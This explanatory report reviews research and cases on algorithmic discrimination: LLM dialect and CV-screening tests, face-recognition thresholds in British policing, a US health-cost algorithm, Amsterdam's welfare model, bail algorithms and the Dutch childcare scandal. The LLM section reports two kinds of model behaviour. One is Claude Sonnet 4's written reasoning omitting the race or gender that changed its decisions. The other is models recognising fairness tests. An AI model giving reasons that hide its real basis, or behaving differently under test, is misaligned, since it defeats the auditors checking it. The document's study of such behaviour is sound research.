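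Two years later, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama 3.1 model on the same matched tweets. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The ratings still favoured standard English, and the gap was larger when a model saw both versions together, as it might when comparing job applicants. Naming the dialect made the gap larger still, the opposite of what one would expect from Hofmann and colleagues' results.

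### CV screening

Early CV tests found disadvantages for women too. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan studied three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that CVs can be ranked by how closely they match a job. Keita and colleagues report that the models favoured women's names in 11.1% of cases. However, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such models can react about as strongly to changes unrelated to race or gender as to changes that signal them. A good test therefore also swaps one man's name for another man's, to measure how much the ranking changes when gender stays the same.

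Gao and colleagues tested 14 chatbot models released between 2023 and 2026. They took about 6,000 real American job advertisements and made four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The table gives the white callback rate minus the Black one for five of the models.

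| Model | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14, consistent with zero |

GPT-3.5 selected only the white candidate for interview in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference far larger than chance would explain (χ² ≈ 186). None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

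Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in web text and then moved towards neutrality. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, and they include only one earlier model for comparison. They also regard a preference in either direction as unequal treatment, which matches the definition of direct discrimination, since it also protects white and male applicants.

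*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports larger gaps when the task was more like real recruitment. Karvonen and Marks added details such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. The preference remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page.

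The models' explanations did not reveal the preference. In 63 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a different decision about the same CV when the applicant's indicated race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer who reads a model's reasons to check for discrimination could easily miss it.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested the most recent of these models. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, received job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients in which only the names differed. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. At the usual one-in-twenty standard, chance alone would produce about two apparent findings, and none remained after they corrected for this. Black and white applicants' shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, on an average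 rate of 56%, so the ratio of the two rates was above 0.99.

A test may find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the patient rankings. Their method recovered the large ones well but not the smallest. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study for hiring, but not for lending or medicine.

This is reassuring about the newest models in simple tasks. But the prompts were minimal, and each model's reasoning was switched off where possible. Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias in simple prompts before they added realistic details. Repeating their harder test on the 2026 models would be more informative.

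### Why the direction of bias differs

Newer models partly explain the shift from favouring men and white applicants to favouring women and Black applicants, but the tasks also differ between studies. In Gao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave women more interviews. Keita and colleagues had another DeepSeek model and four others estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, and all five estimated higher salaries for the male version, by 1% to 2.8% on average. These results are compatible, since an employer's program could invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less.

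Results also depend on how an application signals group membership. Keita and colleagues' male and female CVs differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers held the wording fixed for 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns explained roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and the wording explained the rest.

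Measured racial bias can also depend on how a test conveys race. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 refused requests far more often when a profile stated the user's race than when the user's dialect implied it. Tonneau and others used several signs for the same groups in 14.8 million prompts. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the sign. A researcher who tests only names can't assume the result holds for dialect.

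Looking at race and gender separately can also hide a difference. Keita and colleagues cite a test by An and others in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs. It gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, so its treatment of Black applicants depended on their gender.

The format of the question may also affect which applicants a model favours. In Lukk's earlier study of requests for charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medicine, but they did find that the candidate listed first in a group of four gained about a tenth of a place, as much as any effect of race or gender they measured. An employer can remove that advantage on average by shuffling the list.

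Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study always ranked four applications equally when only the names differed. When asked afterwards what such requests were for, they described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties could reflect the otherwise identical content. When Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models gave that explanation only 2% of the time, so the disguised test is the better one.

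### Instructions and changes inside the model

The simplest remedy is to tell a model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed account of fair hiring. In simple prompts, the instructions brought the gaps close to zero. When Meta's company description was added, Mistral's model preferred Black candidates by 11 points despite the same instructions, up from 2 points. Asking other models to reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates.

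They then tried changing the model itself. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and signs of race or gender tend to shift those numbers in a consistent direction. The edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on invented cases about people from two groups, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjusting for how much each number normally varies. The result is the direction in which the groups differ.
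3. Find each group's average position along that direction, and take the midpoint.
4. Whenever the model reads an application, move its position along that direction to the midpoint and leave everything else alone.

If the two groups average 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. A CV at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and a CV at 1.1 moves up by 0.9, so the model can no longer tell them apart along that line. In symbols, where v is the list of numbers, u the direction (with length 1) and b the midpoint:

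new v = v − (v·u − b)u

This edit worked much better than instructions. In four models whose internal numbers are public, the gaps typically fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, even with the company details and strict selection. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using other clues. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved the bias in smaller models but worked poorly when the prompts changed.

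Editing the models' internal numbers lowered their scores on a general knowledge exam by 0.1 to 3.7 points, a small loss for most of them. A bigger obstacle is that employers who use a commercial chatbot over the internet cannot make these edits. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two racial groups and two sexes, mostly without detailed job descriptions. The improvement held in more realistic prompts, but they did not test it in a company's actual recruitment, the kind of use now at issue in a lawsuit against the software firm Workday.

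Retraining has had more mixed results with dialect. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give the dialect and standard English versions of a tweet the same score, treating the standard English score as correct. The gaps shrank for several traits when the model rated the versions separately, but not consistently when the two appeared side by side. Instructions also helped in most cases, though results varied between runs.

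### Photographs

A photograph of a real person has no single detail that researchers can swap, as they can the name on a CV, so tests of face recognition compare different people under conditions that are as similar as possible. The best-known early study, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

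Police mostly want to know whether two photographs show the same person. A program can wrongly match two different people or miss a match between two pictures of one person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that most of the programs it had tested performed differently across groups. ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, reports that the study covered 189 programs from 99 suppliers, and that some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

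NIST now tests face recognition programs continually. *FRTE Demographics*, whose table dates from March 2025, compares false match rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. NIST sets each program's threshold, the similarity score above which the program declares a match, to allow three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It then divides the false match rate in the worst group by the rate in the best. Because each program has its own ratio, there is no single current figure for face recognition.

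The two errors often have different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height can cause them. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, when a program gives unrelated people in one group higher similarity scores than unrelated people in other groups. Too few training photographs of that group can cause this.

Searching a large collection of photographs magnifies a small difference. If each comparison has a chance m of a false match, the chance of at least one in a search of N photographs is

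1 − (1 − m)^N

With 180,000 photographs, a rate of one in 10 million gives a 1.8% chance, and a rate of one in a million gives a 16% chance. NIST notes that some search programs work differently and need separate tests. In slides from 2026, NIST lists "broad durable gains" in accuracy but warns about the continued use of old programs.

### The match threshold in British police searches

British police forces had such a program. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that they were using version 5.5 when the supplier had reached 5.9. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes its test of the older version in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It reused photographs from a 2022 test of another program, showing 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched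 for these people among about 180,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers from six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. The volunteer's photograph was in the collection in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
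| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches for Black women is almost 100 times the rate for white women. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio to about five but widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 57. The program tends to give unrelated Black women higher similarity scores than unrelated white women, so a very high threshold excludes nearly all false matches, a middle one lets in mostly those of Black women, and a low one lets in many from both groups. A ratio reported without its threshold can therefore be misleading.

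Raising the threshold also makes the program miss a larger share of some groups than of others. At 0.90, it found 98% of the Asian volunteers whose photographs were in the collection, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

False matches mainly affect people whose custody photographs are in the collection, since they could become suspects. NPL calculated who would be falsely matched if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. With this adjustment, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women's share of false top candidates fell from 37% to 9%, while white men's share rose from 4% to 29%. NPL concluded that whom the police search for can matter more than bias in the program. But Black women made up only about 1% of those arrests, so their share of false top candidates was still far out of proportion.

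Police disagreed among themselves about where to set the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. Like the 75 in Samira's city, the threshold reflects a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

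The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. NPL did not test how well they do this. NPL's test photographs were generally of good quality, while police often search with images from security cameras or doorbells. The real database holds about 19 million photographs, roughly 100 times as many as the test collection, so a search at the same threshold has many more chances to produce a false match.

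The government has bought a replacement from Idemia. In NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new program found every volunteer and made no false matches across a wide range of thresholds. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem makes an exception for perfect prediction, so nobody has to choose which group bears more errors within that range. Gaps between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold strict enough to miss 5% of matches overall, the program found 97.4% of Asian volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

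There were no false matches in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, even if we treat the searches as independent. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, so they could get up to 20 false matches a month at that rate, before allowing for the larger database and poorer images. The Home Office planned to test the new program in operation early in 2026.

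## Audits of systems in use

An audit examines a program's decisions about real people, whereas a controlled test uses cases that a researcher has constructed. An audit can therefore detect disadvantages caused by the program's use of postcodes or earnings records, which a test that only swaps names would miss. But auditors need records that outsiders can rarely get and that organisations sometimes never made.

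### What an auditor needs

To audit the program in Samira's city, an auditor would need to know each applicant's score and group, and whether each claim was fraudulent. Suppose inspectors open all 240 flagged files from each group and find 30 frauds in each group. The auditor then knows how reliable the flags are, but not how many frauds the program missed, because nobody opened the other files.

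A random sample of unflagged files would fill that gap. Suppose inspectors open 500 from each group. If the city's records are right and each group contains only 40 frauds, they should find about three among applicants from abroad and perhaps one among the others. If the true rate is 5% in both groups, they should find about 20 and 24. The sample would therefore show whether the fourfold difference in the records is real. It would also subject more than 950 honest people to an inspection, which is easier to defend if the city keeps paying them during it.

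### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Algorithms are easier to audit in health care than in welfare because hospitals record patients' illnesses whether or not an algorithm has flagged the patient. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used such records in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, probably the best-known audit of a system in use. The algorithm helped choose patients for programs that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. The industry estimates that American health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

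The algorithm used one year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the program, and doctors considered anyone in the top 45%. The sample included 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients at equal scores. The test results are important support because a count of diagnoses understates illness in any group that doctors underdiagnose.

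Yet the scores, though badly calibrated for illness, predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because of poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Even a perfect prediction of costs would therefore have ranked Black patients too low for how sick they were. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have missed this problem.

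The study's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The result overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm knows in advance.

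A second experiment gives a more realistic picture. The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each algorithm ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
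| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, but that group then accounted for about a quarter less of total spending. Whether that is a loss depends on the program's purpose, which was partly to cut costs. Obermeyer and colleagues call the original choice to predict cost reasonable, and add that choices of this kind make the bias hard to spot.

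The model's maker repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because they left the rest of the model unchanged, the drop is strong evidence that the original label was the main cause of the gap.

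The study did not name the product, but the press identified it as one from Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that two New York state departments wrote to the company, calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". They told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings. When the study was released, UnitedHealth had issued a statement welcoming the researchers' confirmation that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". The claim about cost was true, but the statement did not address the gap in illness.

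UnitedHealth also said that the score was only one of many things hospitals should consider, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The audit had already tested how much difference doctors made, and they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked.

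Later researchers have used the case to find ways to catch such mistakes sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased label using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the developer and the hospital should have checked what the cost data measured, and for whom, before using the algorithm. The data for that check already existed. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that makers should run basic audits before a product "touches a real patient".

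### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam did run such checks, but its welfare algorithm still failed, as Guo and Geiger (2025) report in MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. They worked with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published its own technical analysis.

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the national childcare benefits scandal broke. Caseworkers were sending suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to replace the caseworkers' first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people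 out of debt collection.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. This type of model let staff see how each data point affected a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would then check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

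Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, among everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
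| Wrongly flagged, among people whose applications needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on applicants without Dutch nationality on the first three measures, but the last measure showed that flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the last measure focused too narrowly on efficiency.

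That choice protects applicants less than it seems to. The figures imply that the staff who labelled the applications thought 47% of the Dutch ones and 60% of the others needed investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, the people flagged would all have been among the 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of others whose applications were in order. Of these applicants, about 26% of the Dutch and 35% of the others would have been needlessly investigated. These percentages are the false positive rates, which matter most to an applicant in Samira's position, and they would still have been unequal.

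In the test, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which is rarely done. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to remove the model's bias by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more than others. In a hypothetical example, past investigators found problems in 40 of 100 Western applicants' files and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants' files. If each problem file counts as 1.25 files for a Western applicant and 0.83 for a non-Western one, each group has a weighted total of about 50 problem files. The clean files get the opposite weights, 0.83 and 1.25. The model should then be less likely to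 treat signs of a non-Western background as signs of a problem.

This is a correction if investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, but a distortion if those applicants really made more mistakes. Records of past investigations can't show which is true. The change worked on the test data, where the two groups' false positive shares became almost the same. But the gap between them in how often flags were wrong grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between parents and other people. The theorems about fairness measures don't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another, and a bad model can often improve on several measures at once.

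In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on real applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports or from April to July according to the register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications and failed both of the city's tests. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

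The model led to too many investigations because more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data scores ordinary applicants too high. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. A longer pilot would have reduced this uncertainty, but it would also have exposed more people to a model that might be discriminating.

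### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But he admitted the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

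Some critics thought no amount of testing could have made the project acceptable. The city had consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients, and had dropped age and several other variables at its request. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A European court would ask a similar question about proportionality, which does not depend on whether the model is biased.

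Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off without anybody noticing. Smola and Smola's theorem about lists of criteria is a general version of the same point. De Zwart also doubted that a government should use data about the past to judge what its citizens will do, and suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International argues that public authorities should not use AI for such decisions at all. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds it difficult to say whether they should, but thinks it may be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

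When the city stopped the Smart Check pilot, it went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, made a good point when he told Guo and Geiger that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Although bias in the old process does not justify replacing it with a model that performs no better, stopping the model left that bias in place, and the city now has less data about it.

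### Rotterdam, Sweden and the United Kingdom

Auditors of other welfare algorithms had less cooperation or different data. Rotterdam had scored welfare recipients for several years, starting in 2017 or 2018, and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The journalists obtained the model through a records request that took more than a year. They could then test it on anonymised data about real residents (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). The model gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch, among others. *Rotterdam Risk Score* points out that language skill can be a proxy for ethnicity. The first version of Amsterdam's model was also biased, although it contained no proxy as obvious as this.

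The Swedish audit had a random sample, which audits usually lack. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed benefits for staying at home with a sick child. A government inspectorate had collected results for parents whom the model selected and for about 1,000 whom the agency selected at random in 2017. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used those data to show that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. It also selected innocent members of those groups more often than other innocent parents. The random sample makes this second finding credible, because without it the agency could have replied that these groups made more mistakes.

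Britain's Department for Work and Pensions audited the machine-learning system it uses to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the internal analysis, from February that year, had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race or sex. The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, because a member of staff always made the final decision. It had released the analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, after a freedom of information request.

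The department is now extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department is testing a model that picks existing claims for review. The department again says that staff will make every decision, while researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. Human decisions may well prevent wrongful cuts, but they come too late to prevent unequal selection, because wrongly selected claimants still have to go through a review. The American doctors' record is also a reason to check how often staff disagree with a score.

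### Algorithms compared with judges

The strongest evidence in favour of algorithms comes from New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared those decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In a simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 42.0% without more crime. It could do this while also reducing the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

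"Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court, which is what the model predicted, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance. The digest adds that the researchers did not assess whether judges should set bail or how much.

As with the unopened files, any such comparison lacks some outcomes. If a judge jails someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. The algorithm might recommend releasing people whom judges jailed, perhaps after noticing something that is not in the file. The researchers dealt with this by relying on differences in leniency between judges, to whom the courts assign cases more or less at random.

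In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 fail to appear. The algorithm then chooses ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known because they were all released. If eight of those ten were among the 18 who failed to appear, the algorithm ends up with 80 releases and 10 failures, a third fewer failures than the strict judge had with the same number of releases.

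This clever comparison does not require guessing what any jailed person would have done. It can test the algorithm's choices about whom to jail among people a judge released, but not its choices about whom to release among people every judge would jail. The headline figures therefore assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar files. They also assume that courts would follow the algorithm.

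A later analysis by Ashesh Rambachan, which allowed for differences in what judges care about, reached a more cautious result. It estimates that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions*. Those mistakes still affect many defendants, but the estimate supports helping or replacing judges where they go wrong more than it supports replacing them everywhere.

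Courts let judges overrule algorithmic bail recommendations, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, so some judges do have information that the algorithm lacks. Making risk scores available may also change decisions less than expected. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider the scores, and *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

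These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that people should decide because machines are biased, but they are also hard to apply to welfare. New York's algorithm had a fairly clear outcome to predict, whether a defendant comes to court, and a huge number of past cases. Amsterdam had 3,400 cases and a label that its own officials admitted was open to interpretation. Each system has to be compared with human decision-makers separately, as Amsterdam tried to do. According to Lighthouse Reports, that comparison lapsed in the pilot because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving nothing to compare it with.

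### Secrecy and missing group data

An audit with good access can measure a gap and sometimes identify its cause, as the health study did by changing the label. It cannot establish that the gap is unlawful, but a lawyer could use the figures to shift the burden of proof to the authority, and without them an applicant may have no evidence to show a court.

Most systems are never audited. France's social security agency confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In the United States, the privacy organisation EPIC asked government agencies about a fraud-detection system made by the company Pondera, and many never replied, although the law requires them to. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reports that some agencies did release contracts, which required Pondera to deliver validation tests of the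 system. The Markup concludes that freedom of information laws are falling short when private companies build the algorithms.

Privacy law can also block auditors' access to data, even when an authority wants to help. Amsterdam disclosed its model but could not legally share data about individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists wrote the tests and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Other authorities could use this method, but it requires trusting the officials. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the differences did not change the main findings.

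Publishing a description of an algorithm is a weaker safeguard than auditing it. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. The entry still lists two advantages, more equal treatment and better selection than staff could manage, but gives no results from the pilot.

Auditors can find only the disparities that their data on groups allow them to look for. Amsterdam did not check whether its model was harder on parents, and outsiders discovered that it was. The British analysis could not reveal a racial disparity because it did not cover race. Amsterdam's audit grouped people by citizenship, so it would have counted a naturalised citizen like Samira as Dutch unless she had kept another nationality. If the model had wrongly flagged naturalised citizens more often, this would have appeared in the figures as bias against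 the Dutch.

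## Court cases, inquiries and individual harms

A court or an inquiry can start from a complaint by someone like Samira, whom an audit might miss. The best-documented cases differ in how much has been proved.

| Case | Rights at stake | Who established the facts | Remedy so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Non-discrimination, data protection | Data protection authority and parliament | A fine, and compensation that is still unfinished |
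| Robert Williams, Detroit | Freedom from unreasonable arrest | His lawyers; the city settled before any trial | $300,000 and new police rules |
| Ed Bridges, South Wales | Privacy, equality | Court of Appeal | A declaration that the police acted unlawfully |
| Derek Mobley and Workday | Equal treatment in hiring | Nobody yet | None |
| Arabic and Hebrew posts on Meta's platforms | Free expression, non-discrimination | A consultancy that Meta hired | Promises of better moderation |

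### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance and settle the exact amount with the tax authority after the year ends. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model, the risk classification model, to help choose which applications to check. The model had learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

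The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials had used nationality when looking for organised fraud, and that in 2018 the tax authority still held the second nationalities of about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years earlier. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

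Amnesty International went further in *Xenophobic Machines*, an October 2021 report that called the model racial profiling. It objected that officials who checked high-scoring applications did not learn why the scores were high, so they had little to go on except the score. It also warned of a feedback loop, since the model could learn from checks it had helped to direct. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation and its legal conclusions are arguments, but it agreed with the regulator that the model used nationality. Neither measured how many families came under suspicion because of that input.

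Applications with high scores went to an official, and what officials did next caused most of the damage. The tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, a family's childcare costs €15,000 and the benefit covers 90%, or €13,500, but the parents have receipts for only €14,000. Under a proportional rule, they would be entitled to 90% of €14,000, or €12,600, and the authority would reclaim €900, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule it would reclaim the full €13,500.

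Officials refused payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. A separate anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents, for example because they all used a childminding agency the team suspected. These group investigations did not depend on the model. The highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

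Chouldechova's formula, which multiplies a difference in false positive rates by a difference in penalties, gives a rough idea of how the model and the rule combined. Suppose that, among parents with the €1,000 gap in their receipts, the model sends 10% of foreign parents and 5% of Dutch parents to an official. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the foreign parents lose on average 5% × €13,500 = €675 more than the Dutch parents. Under the proportional rule, they lose 5% × €900 = €45 more. Removing nationality from the model might have eliminated the difference between the groups, but it would not have helped the Dutch parents who owed €13,500 because of missing receipts.

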